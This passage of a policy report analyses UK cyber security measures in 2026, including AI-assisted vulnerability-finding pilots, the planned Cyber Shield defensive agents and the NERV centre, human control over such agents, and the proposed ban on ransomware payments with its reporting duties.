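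The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with ordinary tools. A department could run a conventional scanner and a frontier model on the same repositories, then ask reviewers to judge the results without knowing which tool produced them. The published accounts of the pilots include no such test. The closest evidence is a remark in June by Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, that AI models were finding flaws in government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*). This is an informed opinion from someone close to the work, but he gave no number of flaws and did not separate the model's contribution from that of the engineers.

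The results do support the narrower conclusion that teams using AI found serious weaknesses in government code that departments' usual methods had missed, and found them in time for departments to repair the critical ones. That is a good reason to continue, even if a cheaper scanner would have caught some of the weaknesses.

The pilots did not find every flaw. Lojo (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that in November a researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in government code. If those flaws were in repositories that the pilots had scanned, the models or the people checking their output missed them. If they were elsewhere, the pilots covered too little of the code. The second explanation is less damaging and would support the case for the extension.

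#### What the extension adds

News outlets reported the 1,352 flaws again in December, for example in iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026), but Narayan had given Parliament the number seven weeks earlier. On 1 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport added that departments had fixed every critical flaw from the pilots and that it had no evidence that attackers had exploited any of the findings.

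Press reports that week also described a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. This flaw closely resembles the GitHub flaw from the June case study. If the two are the same, that is further evidence that the pilots' total includes the hackathons.

According to Chapman, the government has allocated another £24 million to extend the programme to more systems, especially the riskiest ones. That is more than 1,800 times what the hackathons spent on tokens. Scanning larger and more complicated systems will cost more, but tokens are very unlikely to account for most of the money. The money would do the most good if it paid for engineers to check and fix the flaws the models find.

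The next systems will also be harder to work on. The hackathons used public code that departments had already reviewed and could change themselves. A high-risk system may be old, closed and partly controlled by a supplier, so all the obstacles described above could apply at once. The pilots' averages are therefore a poor guide to the extension's results. An old system might well have more flaws per repository, and a smaller share of them might be properly repaired.

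### Repairing known flaws faster

Narayan argued that government was already improving, saying that a central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight (quoted in Muncaster). This result concerns the speed of repair, whereas the hackathons and pilots mainly measured discovery. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that frontier AI produced the improvement.

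Cutting repair time by 84% could matter more than finding many new flaws. If an attacker needs one day to write an exploit, the cut shortens a department's exposure from 49 days to seven, though the NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours.

Narayan said that the service had "helped", so other causes may also have contributed. In the passage Muncaster quotes, Narayan did not specify the kinds of weakness or whether the figures were averages. If eight days is an average, a few dangerous flaws could still stay open for months.

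AI scanning will make this improvement harder to sustain. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that frontier models have sped up the discovery of flaws while repair lags behind, and that the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching them over weeks or months no longer works. If a department can repair 20 flaws a week and a new scanner finds 40, the backlog will grow by 20 every week, and the average repair time will eventually rise even though the engineers work as fast as before. Good ranking ensures that engineers fix the worst flaws promptly, but it does not reduce the backlog.

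### The Government Cyber Action Plan

The coordination centre described its hackathons as a way to put the Government Cyber Action Plan into practice. The plan came with more than £210 million and made a new Government Cyber Unit responsible for coordinating security across the public sector. The unit led the two pilots and now runs the extension. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026), the government wanted to tackle problems that public bodies could not solve alone, respond to threats faster and recover from attacks sooner.

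In 2022 the government set a target for the whole public sector to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. It admitted in the plan, in January 2026, that it would miss this target.

The hardening programme will help with that target less than one might expect, because the target was about known vulnerabilities and finding new ones gives departments more to repair. The monitoring service fits the target better because it gets departments to deal with known weaknesses sooner. Both are worth having, but the number of new vulnerabilities found does not measure progress towards the 2030 goal.

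Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute doubted that the government plan had enough money or strong enough mechanisms. If more than a quarter of the public sector's technology is risky and outdated, £210 million will not replace much of it, and departments will have to pay for most of the replacement from their own budgets.

The doubt about mechanisms applies to AI scanning. A central unit can find a flaw in a department's code, but the department runs the service and decides when to take it offline for repairs. Narayan spoke of "participating departments" and promised to "continue to work with" departments on the highest-risk systems, which sounds voluntary. That may be enough for a critical flaw with an easy fix, but is less likely to be when the repair means closing a benefits system for a weekend or paying a supplier to rewrite it.

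A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 led officials to take systems offline as a precaution. Chapman reports signs that the attackers may have used AI tools, and that Burnham responded by ordering a review of the government's cyber defences.

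## Cyber Shield and the NCSC's AI vulnerability centre

The hardening programme covers only the public sector, but private companies run much of Britain's critical national infrastructure. The autumn Budget funded two systems that would also reach those companies: Cyber Shield, with its defensive AI agents, and the NCSC's National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV).

Cyber Shield and the NCSC's AI vulnerability centre accompany the National Cyber Action Plan. For Cyber Shield, the clearest evidence of this is Jarvis's remark in the April 2026 press release *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* that the work on AI defences "sits alongside" what the government was doing through the plan.

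### From Jarvis's appeal to the Budget

Jarvis made the original appeal at CYBERUK on 22 April, soon after Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in testing. He argued that the government could not protect critical infrastructure by buying off-the-shelf products, and asked frontier AI companies to "co-develop" national defences with it. The government would contribute classified intelligence about attackers, and the companies engineers and speed. He told them that "true responsibility goes beyond releasing enterprise software", but announced no contract, budget or deadline.

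The project has had several names. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* called it a "national cyber shield" on the day of Jarvis's speech, although the phrase does not appear in the government's published text. On 27 May, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said in a lecture at Bletchley Park that her agency had a blueprint for "a new national cyber defence capability" built on AI agents (SecurityWeek, *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*, 2026). The NCSC published a fuller account on 7 July under the name Cyber Shield. These are almost certainly the same project, since Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, traced Cyber Shield to Keast-Butler's lecture, and Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*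 connects the lecture to Jarvis's speech.

On 24 October, HM Treasury announced funding for both systems in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

### What the agents would do

The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) lists three tasks for the agents: detection, analysis and response. If an intruder logged in to an electricity company's network with a stolen password, an agent might detect that the account was opening files its owner never uses. It would then analyse how the intruder got in and which other machines the account had reached. It might respond by locking the account and disconnecting those machines. A human team can do all this, but the NCSC fears that people will be too slow. In July it had not yet seen an attack run autonomously from start to finish on real systems, but it expected such attacks to come.

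The July blueprint also includes agents that attack. "Red" agents would probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them, a pairing that security teams borrowed from military exercises. The NCSC listed six functions that the whole system would need:

- Reliable and explainable AI. An organisation has to be able to trust an agent on a live system and find out why it acted.
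- Federated agents. Each organisation would control its own agents, but the agents could recognise one another and work together on national operations.
- Vulnerability discovery and mitigation. Agents would find flaws and deal with them "beyond human scale".
- Coordinated detection and response. If one organisation's agents spotted an intruder, agents elsewhere could look for the same signs.
- National-level scanning. Automated tools would check important British internet addresses for exposed flaws, and analysts would combine the results to see how exposed the country is.
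- National-level mitigation. Automated systems would quickly block known malicious websites and networks across the country.

Automated scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, and the NCSC admitted that some functions need "significant progress in research". It therefore intends to start by finding flaws and threats and to automate repairs later, as ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* explains. That order makes sense because a bad repair can stop a service, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time.

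The first users will be the teams that defend government networks and critical sectors. TechRadar's *GCHQ debuts world first AI cyber defense system to detect threats* adds telecoms providers and other firms of high national value. A small manufacturer is unlikely to get its own agent soon. The NCSC hopes eventually to move to "commercially-scalable solutions", which seems to mean products that companies would buy. The manufacturer could benefit sooner from national blocking through its internet provider.

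#### What stays with people

The NCSC wants agents to work under the "control and authority of their owners", in the words of Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. An agent's owner is the organisation whose network it defends, so the NCSC would not, for example, access a power company's systems remotely.

The electricity company could keep control by approving each change, or by setting limits in advance and letting the agent act within them. Approving each change would require someone to be available at any hour to decide whether to disconnect the machines. The NCSC wants owners to authorise "significant real-time changes", which suggests the second arrangement, and only the second would be fast enough to justify the project. People would still make the important decisions, but they would decide in advance which machines the agent may disconnect, for how long,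 and who can overrule it.

Stan noted that in the Budget announcement, the Treasury gave no date for deploying the tools and did not say how far they would act without human oversight.

#### What the first phase delivers

Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund, in which British AI and security companies will compete for money to develop solutions. It also pays for "scoping" a regulatory sandbox, which means planning how companies could test agents under a regulator's supervision. HM Treasury did not itemise the other £35 million. The work it has described for the first phase is therefore mostly preparation. The NCSC plans to "test, iterate, scale" the rollout, with no timeline.

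The sandbox could be the more useful of the two. Before a water company lets an agent change its control systems, it will want to know what its regulator will do if the agent cuts off the supply by mistake. Without an answer, the company's lawyers may well refuse to allow the agent, however good it is.

### What the AI companies have agreed to

The government has invited outside organisations to help build Cyber Shield but has not yet announced a commitment from any AI company. Jarvis issued the first invitation in April. The Cabinet Office then approached AI companies, according to Digital Watch. In July the NCSC asked frontier labs, infrastructure operators, academics and security firms to get in touch, saying that government could not build the system alone.

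In the October announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but those credits are for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. AISI's access to new models for testing is also separate from the NCSC centre. Companies may have agreed to more in private, which would be normal for work with an intelligence agency.

The challenge fund does not obviously provide what Jarvis asked for either. He was addressing the developers of the most capable models, most of which are American, and the fund is for "UK AI and cyber security innovators". British firms could build good agents on American models, but that would be closer to buying a product than to developing one together.

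### What NERV will search

The Treasury described NERV in one sentence, saying it will use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities "across our critical infrastructure and the economy". In the week before the announcement, a set of flaws known as PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline. When flaws like these appear, defenders first need to know which organisations run the affected software, but many organisations do not have a full list of their own systems.

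There are three places NERV could look, and each needs a different kind of access:

- Machines that face the internet. A scanner sends a harmless request to each address and reads the reply, which often reveals the product and its version. The NCSC already does active scanning, as The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense* pointed out.
- The inside of a company's network. An outside scan cannot see this, so NERV would need the company's permission.
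- The software itself. To find a zero-day, an AI model needs the code or at least a working copy of the product, and the supplier may have to provide it.

The Treasury did not say which of these NERV will do. NERV's full name suggests at least the first, since "exposure" normally refers to weaknesses that an outsider can reach. That work would overlap with the national scanning planned for Cyber Shield, which NERV may end up supplying.

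The Treasury also did not explain who would be told about a flaw or who would fix it. The NCSC already issues warnings in two ways. NCSC Early Warning is a free service that notifies British organisations of malicious activity if they have signed up. The NCSC also issues public alerts, such as *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, which urged organisations to deal promptly with flaws in a widely used networking product. Attackers were already exploiting two of the flaws. A private warning is safer when no patch exists, because attackers read public alerts too. With either kind of warning, it is up to the owner of the affected system to fix the flaw.

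### A flaw in a water company's software

In this invented example, 12 of England's private water companies use the same program to let engineers control pumps remotely, and an AI tool at NERV finds a way past the program's login page. The first step assumes that NERV has a copy of the program, and the third assumes that it uses the NCSC's existing channels.

| Step | What has to happen | Must a private owner act? |
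|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI tool finds the flaw, and an NCSC specialist confirms it on a test copy | No |
| 2 | The supplier accepts the finding, then writes and tests a patch | Yes, the supplier |
| 3 | The NCSC identifies the users. Its scans reveal seven, and the supplier's customer list gives the other five | Yes, the supplier |
| 4 | Each water company reads the warning and finds every copy of the program | Yes, the water company |
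| 5 | Until the patch is ready, each company switches off remote access and sends engineers to the pumps | Yes, the water company |
| 6 | Each company tests the patch, chooses a safe time and installs it | Yes, the water company |
| 7 | Each company checks whether anyone broke in before the repair | Yes, the water company |
| 8 | The NCSC scans again. The five companies it cannot see from outside have to confirm the repair themselves | Yes, for those five |

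The government fully controls only the first step. The NCSC has an advisory role and no regulatory powers, so it can urge a water company to install the patch but cannot order it to.

Suppose a flaw like this once took three weeks to find and six to repair. If AI cuts the search to an hour, the total falls from nine weeks to about six. NERV speeds up the search, which AI has already made fast. In this example, even an instant search would save only another hour.

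Cyber Shield could speed up the rest. A blue agent at each company could find every copy of the program and close remote access within minutes, under rules the company had agreed beforehand, and a red agent could check that the access was closed. Automated patching might follow, though the supplier would still have to produce the patch. NERV's value therefore depends heavily on progress in Cyber Shield or on operators hiring more engineers. Automated repair is the function furthest from existing.

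### Where the design could fail

#### Too many flaws, and a list of them

The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will address "decades of technical debt", meaning postponed maintenance and improvements (NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*). NERV would add to that wave. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told SecurityWeek that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep most of the organisations that national resilience depends on from operating at machine speed. The best remedy is probably to use the combined results to choose which flaws to target. If 300 companies have the same flawed product, its supplier can write one patch for all of them, which takes less work than repairing 300 unrelated flaws.

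Slow repair creates a second danger, because NERV would have to keep a record of the flaws it found. If it found 1,000 flaws a month and owners took three months on average to fix each one, the record would contain about 3,000 open flaws at any time. If owners took two weeks, it would contain fewer than 500. Anyone who stole the record would have a guide to the weak points of British infrastructure. The NCSC could reduce the risk by leaving the details with each organisation and holding only totals centrally, which would suit Cyber Shield's federated design. But NERV exists largely to provide a national picture, and holding only totals would make that picture less detailed.

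GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, also breaks into foreign systems and sometimes keeps flaws secret in order to use them. In 2018 it published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, with disclosure as the default. Companies will be more willing to open their networks and code to NERV if the government says whether that process applies to flaws NERV finds.

#### Changes to live systems

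The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that attackers can let an AI agent experiment without caring much if it breaks something, while a defender such as a water company does have to care.

Even a low error rate adds up at national scale. If agents made 50 changes a day at each of 200 sites, and 99.9% of the changes were harmless, ten a day would still cause trouble. Most would be minor, such as locking out an employee, but one might cut a control room off from its pumps. Agents that run on the same model could also make the same mistake everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no AI agent, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

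An attacker who took over one organisation's agent could send false warnings to other organisations' agents, and perhaps get them to disconnect healthy systems. The NCSC's requirement that agents be able to identify and trust one another is therefore a hard security problem in itself. A cautious rollout would let agents recommend changes at first, then make only changes that an engineer can easily reverse, and leave changes to pumps and valves until last.

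#### Foreign models

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, and Narayan said of the Budget package that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the strongest models are American, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could bar foreigners from using some of them. If every blue agent ran on one such model, the US government could disable part of Britain's defences by cutting off access.

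Britain could reduce this risk without building its own frontier model by making the agents work with several models and keeping an open-weight one on British computers as a reserve. The reserve would be weaker, and although such a gap mattered little for scanning code in the government hackathons, it could matter much more against an attacker using the newest model. Owners would also want to know whether details of their unfixed flaws leave the country whenever an agent uses a model abroad.

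A guest commentary published by RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will depend on what people can still add, such as niche skills. On that view, trained British staff matter as much to sovereignty as who made the model.

### Are organisations ready for it?

Galbraith (2026) wrote in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (TechTarget, 25 November) that the success of NERV and Cyber Shield "hinges on execution, not just technology". Three people at security companies had made more specific versions of this criticism in July. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that most organisations suffering breaches were "failing to get the basics right", and that many intrusions come from a bad process or setting that an AI agent would not flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought the hardest part would be getting government, infrastructure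 operators and private industry to share intelligence that others could trust and act on. Kevin Marriott of Immersive wanted to know how the government would handle the models' output, and warned against "ungoverned AI without clear oversight". All three work for companies that sell security services, but none of their points depends on buying those companies' products.

The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published three weeks before Galbraith's article, is the closest thing to an official response to it. It largely matches his view and calls for urgent investment in resilience. The agency's July account of Cyber Shield had also told organisations to patch quickly and rely less on old systems, according to Conventus Law.

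The main disagreement is about what to do first. The autumn attacks support Jepson because they relied on old weaknesses, while the Zero Energy test supports the NCSC because a defence against that kind of attacker will take years to build. The criticism applies more strongly to NERV than to Cyber Shield, because research on agents can go ahead while companies catch up on their patching, but a centre that finds flaws helps only the companies that are able to fix them.

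## Banning ransom payments and requiring reports

The government's ransomware measures would ban some victims from paying ransoms and require many more to report attacks to the government. They apply once an attacker is in, whereas Cyber Shield and NERV are meant to keep attackers out. Both measures are confirmed, and ministers have given more detail about them than about anything else in the National Cyber Action Plan.

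Ministers intend to put both the ban on ransom payments and the reporting requirement in the National Security Bill. Martin reported in November 2026 that the bill was due the following year. Until Parliament passes it, a British victim can lawfully pay a ransom unless the money would go to someone under sanctions or fund terrorism.

### Who may not pay, and who must report

The ban would apply to the whole public sector, including hospitals, councils and schools, and to operators of critical national infrastructure. According to the BBC, as cited in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026), it would also apply when attackers threaten to publish stolen files without locking anything, and organisations that break it could face fines.

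Councils will know that the ban applies to them, but a private company may not know until the government tells it that it is classed as critical infrastructure. For security reasons, the government will not publish the list of operators. Britain has 13 critical infrastructure sectors, including communications, finance and food. According to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*, it is not yet settled which internet providers, cloud platforms and data centres the ban will include. In the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), officials estimated that a ban would affect about 12,500 public bodies and 26,700 infrastructure operators. They calculated the second figure as 1% of all private organisations, so it is little more than a guess.

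Medium and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. Jarvis took the size limits from the Companies Act 2006. Under the thresholds in force since April 2025, a company is small if it meets two of three tests: turnover of up to £15 million, assets of up to £7.5 million and up to 50 employees. A manufacturer with 60 staff and £20 million in turnover would therefore have to report.

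The government proposed the same two reports in 2025, and Bird & Bird's *UK Government consults on ransomware incident reporting* describes what they would have contained. In the first, the victim would say whether it had received a ransom demand, could recover by itself and could identify the gang. In the second, it would explain how the attackers got in and what it had done to strengthen its defences.

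Smaller businesses would only be encouraged to report. More than 300 businesses reported voluntarily in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office. Those that report to the police can get help from specialist officers.

Organisations outside the ban could still pay ransoms, but would have to notify the government within 24 hours of paying. CircleID's wording suggests that this applies to small firms too, but Martin wrote that the new regime covers only medium and large organisations. The bill will have to specify whether small firms are included.

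### What survived from the 2025 consultation

The Home Office consulted on three proposals between January and April 2025. Only the ban has come through largely unchanged.

| | Proposed in 2025 | Announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on payments | Public bodies and regulated infrastructure operators | Public bodies and infrastructure operators |
| Other victims' payments | Victim declares its intention to pay, and officials can block the payment | Victim notifies the government within 24 hours after paying |
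| Reports of attacks | Several options, including a duty on every victim | Duty on medium and large organisations |

The consultation drew 273 responses, 233 of them in survey form. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) gives these results:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Ban payments by public bodies and infrastructure operators? | 72% | 23% |
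| Include their suppliers in the ban? | 62% | 27% |
| Allow exceptions to the ban? | 43% | 40% |
| Extend the ban further, or to everyone? | 50% | 37% |
| Check all other payments in advance? | 47% | 44% |

These respondents chose to take part, and 39% of them answered as individuals, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion across British business. They are more useful for comparing groups. Among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, whose organisations would be barred from paying ransoms, 82% supported the ban, compared with 69% of the rest.

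#### The check that disappeared

Under the second proposal, a company that wanted to pay would have had to tell the government first. Officials would have offered advice and reviewed the payment, and could have blocked it if the money might reach a sanctioned criminal or a terrorist group. If they did not block it, the company would have decided for itself whether to pay. The Home Office stressed that it would never "approve" a payment.

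In July 2025 the government promised to keep developing this check. Martin found no mention of it in either the December announcement or Jarvis's statement to Parliament. The government has not explained the omission, but the consultation points to likely reasons. Only 36% of organisations supported an economy-wide check, compared with 64% of individuals. Respondents also worried about how long officials would take to decide while a company stood idle. At £18.3 million over ten years, it was the most expensive of the six options the Home Office costed.

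The 24-hour notice is a weak substitute. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and completed payments cannot be reversed. The notice will help investigators trace the money, but the company has to work out for itself, under pressure, whether the gang is under sanctions, which is harder because gangs change their names.

#### Fewer reports

The reporting duty has also narrowed. The most popular reporting option, with 63% in favour, was a duty on every victim, including individuals. Fewer than 1% of British businesses have 50 or more employees, though these provide about half of private-sector jobs. The narrower duty spares small firms some paperwork during a crisis, but it leaves the government relying on voluntary reports to learn about attacks on most of the country's businesses.

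The government knows very little about how many ransomware attacks there are. In 2025 officials estimated that requiring every private organisation to report attacks would produce 2,984 reports a year, with a range of 858 to 13,002. They took the number of ransomware cases reported to the data protection regulator and, to allow for unreported ones, divided it by the share of victims thought to pay ransoms. There is no obvious reason why the share who pay should match the share who report. Even a partial count would be a big improvement on this estimate.

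### What a ban does to an attacker's sums

Ransomware gangs want money, so a simple sum captures the argument for a ban:

**expected return = (chance of payment × ransom) − cost of the attack**

Suppose a gang demands £500,000 and spends £20,000 on each attack. Both figures are invented. The gang breaks even when the chance of payment is 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4%. The Home Office used three estimates of how often victims pay, and they give these results:

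| Chance of payment | Expected return per attack | Fall needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | £35,000 | 64% |
| 22% | £90,000 | 82% |
| 33% | £145,000 | 88% |

In the middle case, the ban would have to prevent more than four in five payments for the gang to lose money on an average attack. A law that most organisations obeyed could do this. If nine in ten would-be payers complied, the chance of payment would fall from 22% to 2.2%, and the gang would lose an average of £9,000 per attack.

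The payment rates are uncertain. The lowest comes from the security company Trend Micro and covers Europe. The highest is a National Crime Agency estimate of how many British victims engaged with one gang, LockBit, and some of them may have negotiated without paying. The middle figure is the midpoint between the two.

AI makes attacks harder to deter with a ban. If AI cut the cost of an attack to £5,000, the break-even point would drop to 1%. The gang could then make £6,000 per attack even if nine in ten victims obeyed the law.

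Criminals can also make money from stolen data, which the Home Office notes they can sell or use for fraud. A ban on ransom payments does not stop this income. The attack in the earlier example cost £20,000 and lost £9,000 on average. If the gang could also sell the victim's data for £10,000, it would make an average profit of £1,000.

Ransom money hardly matters to hostile states that want to spy on a power company or switch off its control room. The NCSC linked about three-quarters of the recent incidents affecting critical infrastructure to states, so the ban on payments could leave much of the threat to those operators in place.

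#### Will the attackers notice?

The calculation depends on the gang knowing that its victim cannot pay. RUSI held a workshop in early 2025 with 38 people, many of whom worked in infrastructure security, incident response or insurance. Zorz reports that some of them doubted a ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers take whatever target they can find and do not single out Britain. They also thought that British victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the world total.

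If five of a gang's 100 victims are British and the ban applies to one of those five, the average chance of payment falls from 22% to 21.8%, which is too small a change for a gang that attacks at random to notice.

But even if gangs first break into networks at random, they can get into many with little effort and then choose which ones deserve days of work. Suppose a gang has access to both a British water company and a foreign manufacturer, but has time to attack only one. If the ban halves the water company's chance of paying from 22% to 11%, attacking it is still worth £35,000. Attacking the manufacturer is worth £90,000, so the gang chooses the manufacturer. A ban can therefore protect a victim even if attacking it would still be profitable.

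The ban protects the organisations it covers by diverting gangs to other victims. The Home Office considered the risk of displacement to other British firms low because it saw ransomware attacks as opportunistic. That reasoning undercuts its own case for the ban, since gangs that pick targets too indiscriminately to be displaced would not be deterred either. The department argues more convincingly that the country is still safer if attacks move from hospitals to less critical businesses.

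Keeping the list unpublished weakens the ban's deterrent effect where it is needed most. Any gang can recognise a hospital, but it may not know whether a data centre or a software supplier is on the list. It cannot rely on the victim's word, because every victim has a reason to claim that it cannot pay. Martin asked the government how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is covered, and got no answer.

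Government policy already forbids using central government funds for ransoms, and attackers have hit public bodies anyway, which is the best evidence that a ban would not be a strong deterrent. The British Library, which receives most of its funding from the government, refused to pay after an attack in October 2023. The gang put the stolen data up for auction and then published about 600 gigabytes of it. The attack severely restricted research services for two months, and full recovery took much longer. A law would be clearer than a spending policy and might become better known among criminals. But many public bodies were probably unlikely to pay already, so the ban can reduce the chance of payment only a little. It would make the most difference for private infrastructure operators.

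### The case against a ban

#### A hospital that cannot recover

If a gang encrypted a hospital's patient records and backups, doctors could not see test results or allergies, and rebuilding the systems might take six weeks. The gang might offer a working key for £500,000. Under the ban, the hospital's managers would have to refuse, even if they believed that paying would save lives. Refusing would mostly protect other hospitals by deterring future attacks, while the harm would fall on this hospital's current patients.

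The attack on Synnovis shows how serious that harm can be. Synnovis is a joint venture between a private company and the NHS that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Criminals attacked it in June 2024, and it did not pay the ransom. By late September, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. One of the trusts, King's College Hospital, later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

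Nobody can know whether paying would have shortened the disruption. A decryption key does not remove the intruders or rebuild damaged systems. In 2021 the gang that had attacked Ireland's health service handed over its key for free, and full recovery still took about four months. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which organisations that paid had costs only 2.2% lower than those that refused, excluding the ransom. That comparison is weak evidence of how much a hospital would save by paying, because the organisations that paid may have been in a worse position to begin with.

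The better defence of the ban is that although each victim may be better off paying, every payment encourages criminals to attack similar victims. A law can solve this problem if enough organisations obey it, but advice cannot, because the victims with the most to gain from paying will ignore it.

Allowing ransom payments only when lives are at risk could give gangs a reason to endanger hospital patients, even though it seems the obvious compromise. National security and public safety were the main reasons respondents gave for wanting exceptions. The Cabinet Office called the ban on infrastructure operators "outright" and mentioned no exceptions. If ministers keep to that, they should give hospitals enough help with backups and recovery to make refusing to pay bearable.

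The Home Office left infrastructure suppliers, such as Synnovis, out of its cost estimates and was still working out how to treat them in July 2025. If the ban covers hospitals but not the companies that test their patients' blood, a gang can cause much of the same harm by attacking one of those companies.

#### Payments in secret

Kev Breen of the security company Immersive, quoted in Professional Security's *UK government measures to tackle ransomware*, warns that a victim that cannot recover may be tempted to pay and keep quiet. TechRadar's *Ransomware and the UK’s proposed ban on payments* adds that some might route payments offshore, beyond British jurisdiction. Respondents to the consultation also raised the possibility that a foreign parent company could pay for its British subsidiary.

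The Home Office expects reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse illegal payments, so victims who still wanted to pay would have to look for disreputable ones. A council would struggle to hide such a payment from its auditors, but a private operator with an overseas parent might find it easier.

The payment ban and the reporting requirement work against each other when an operator pays illegally, because it cannot then report the attack honestly without admitting an offence. The government would lose information about some of the worst cases, and the gang could demand more money to keep the payment secret.

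#### Punishing the victim

Fines raise a fairness problem. When the government fines a council, the money comes out of local services for the same residents whose data the gang stole. techUK argued in its response to the consultation that victims "need support not punishment". RUSI's commentary *Ransomware* says that many victims already stay silent because they fear the consequences of being open.

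Without a penalty, the ban would be little more than the advice that public bodies already receive. In the survey, 44% of respondents thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties were, while only 7% wanted none. One organisation suggested letting the enforcing authority consider the circumstances before imposing a penalty. That seems sensible for a hospital in an emergency, as long as gangs cannot count on leniency.

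#### The firms left outside

In September 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy wrote to Jarvis about attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover. Most large private companies could still pay ransoms under the new law, so they would remain attractive to gangs. (Food is one of the 13 infrastructure sectors, so a supermarket chain might receive one of the government's letters.) The attack on Jaguar Land Rover showed that a company not usually thought of as critical infrastructure can still badly damage the economy when it stops work.

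Extending the ban to everyone would remove that difference but create a harsher one between firms that can recover their data without paying and firms that can't. The Home Office accepted that some small firms can recover their data only by paying, and it found little industry support for a complete ban.

#### What the official costs leave out

Officials estimated that the targeted ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years, almost all of it for running the scheme. They left out the extra recovery costs of victims who could no longer pay ransoms, which are the costs critics care about most. They also put no monetary value on the benefits.

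A break-even test for a wider £29.3 million package used a hypothetical cyber attack on the electricity grid in the south and east of England. By this calculation, the package would more than pay for itself if it made such an attack 5% less likely. The 5% was an assumption. The scenario was also not specific to ransomware, and its well-resourced attacker might not want a ransom at all, so the test is of little use in judging the ban.

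### Is the ban the first of its kind?

North Carolina and Florida already ban public bodies from paying ransoms, under laws passed in 2021 and 2022 respectively. North Carolina's law also forbids them to negotiate with the attackers. The British ban would be unusual in covering a whole country and in including private infrastructure operators. The Cabinet Office described it as "first-of-its-kind", which is fair only if it means that combination.

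Researchers could test whether the American bans deter attacks by comparing attacks on public bodies in those two states with attacks in similar states, before and after the bans. They would need to treat the number of disclosed payments with caution, since anyone who paid illegally would have a reason to hide it. Even if attacks clearly fell, the same might not happen among Britain's private operators, which have more ways to pay in secret.

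Compulsory reporting already exists in Australia, which since May 2025 has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. The British rule would require victims to report an attack even if they don't pay, so it should provide more information about failed extortion. Australia's turnover threshold is much lower, so its rule applies to many smaller firms that the British one would not cover.

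The Home Office wrote in January 2025 that reporting regimes in other countries had "varying successes". It gave no figures, and Australia's rule on reporting ransom payments had not yet taken effect.

Other countries' choices matter because ransomware gangs work internationally. In 2023, 40 members of the international Counter Ransomware Initiative made a non-binding agreement that institutions under their governments would not pay ransoms. If several large economies turned this into law and extended it to private operators, the average chance of payment would fall by much more than Britain could achieve alone.

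### Sanctions and operations against the gangs

Britain already targets the gangs' income in other ways, including sanctions. It has imposed them on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, at least 27 of them after the Home Office reported a total of 36 in January 2025.

When Britain sanctions a ransomware criminal, it becomes illegal for any British organisation to pay him, whatever its size or sector. This is more useful than freezing his assets, which has little direct effect on a man in Russia with no British bank account. But sanctions deter payments only if victims can tell who attacked them and believe that somebody will enforce the law. Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. The abandoned check on payments would have helped with both identification and enforcement.

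Police and intelligence agencies can also disrupt the gangs. LockBit rented its ransomware and equipment to other criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners seized much of that equipment. According to the Home Office, many affiliates then earned nothing, despite having spent heavily on their attacks. The operation both raised the cost of an attack and cut the chance of payment, and it required nothing of victims. But LockBit was back online within a week, so operations like this have to be repeated.

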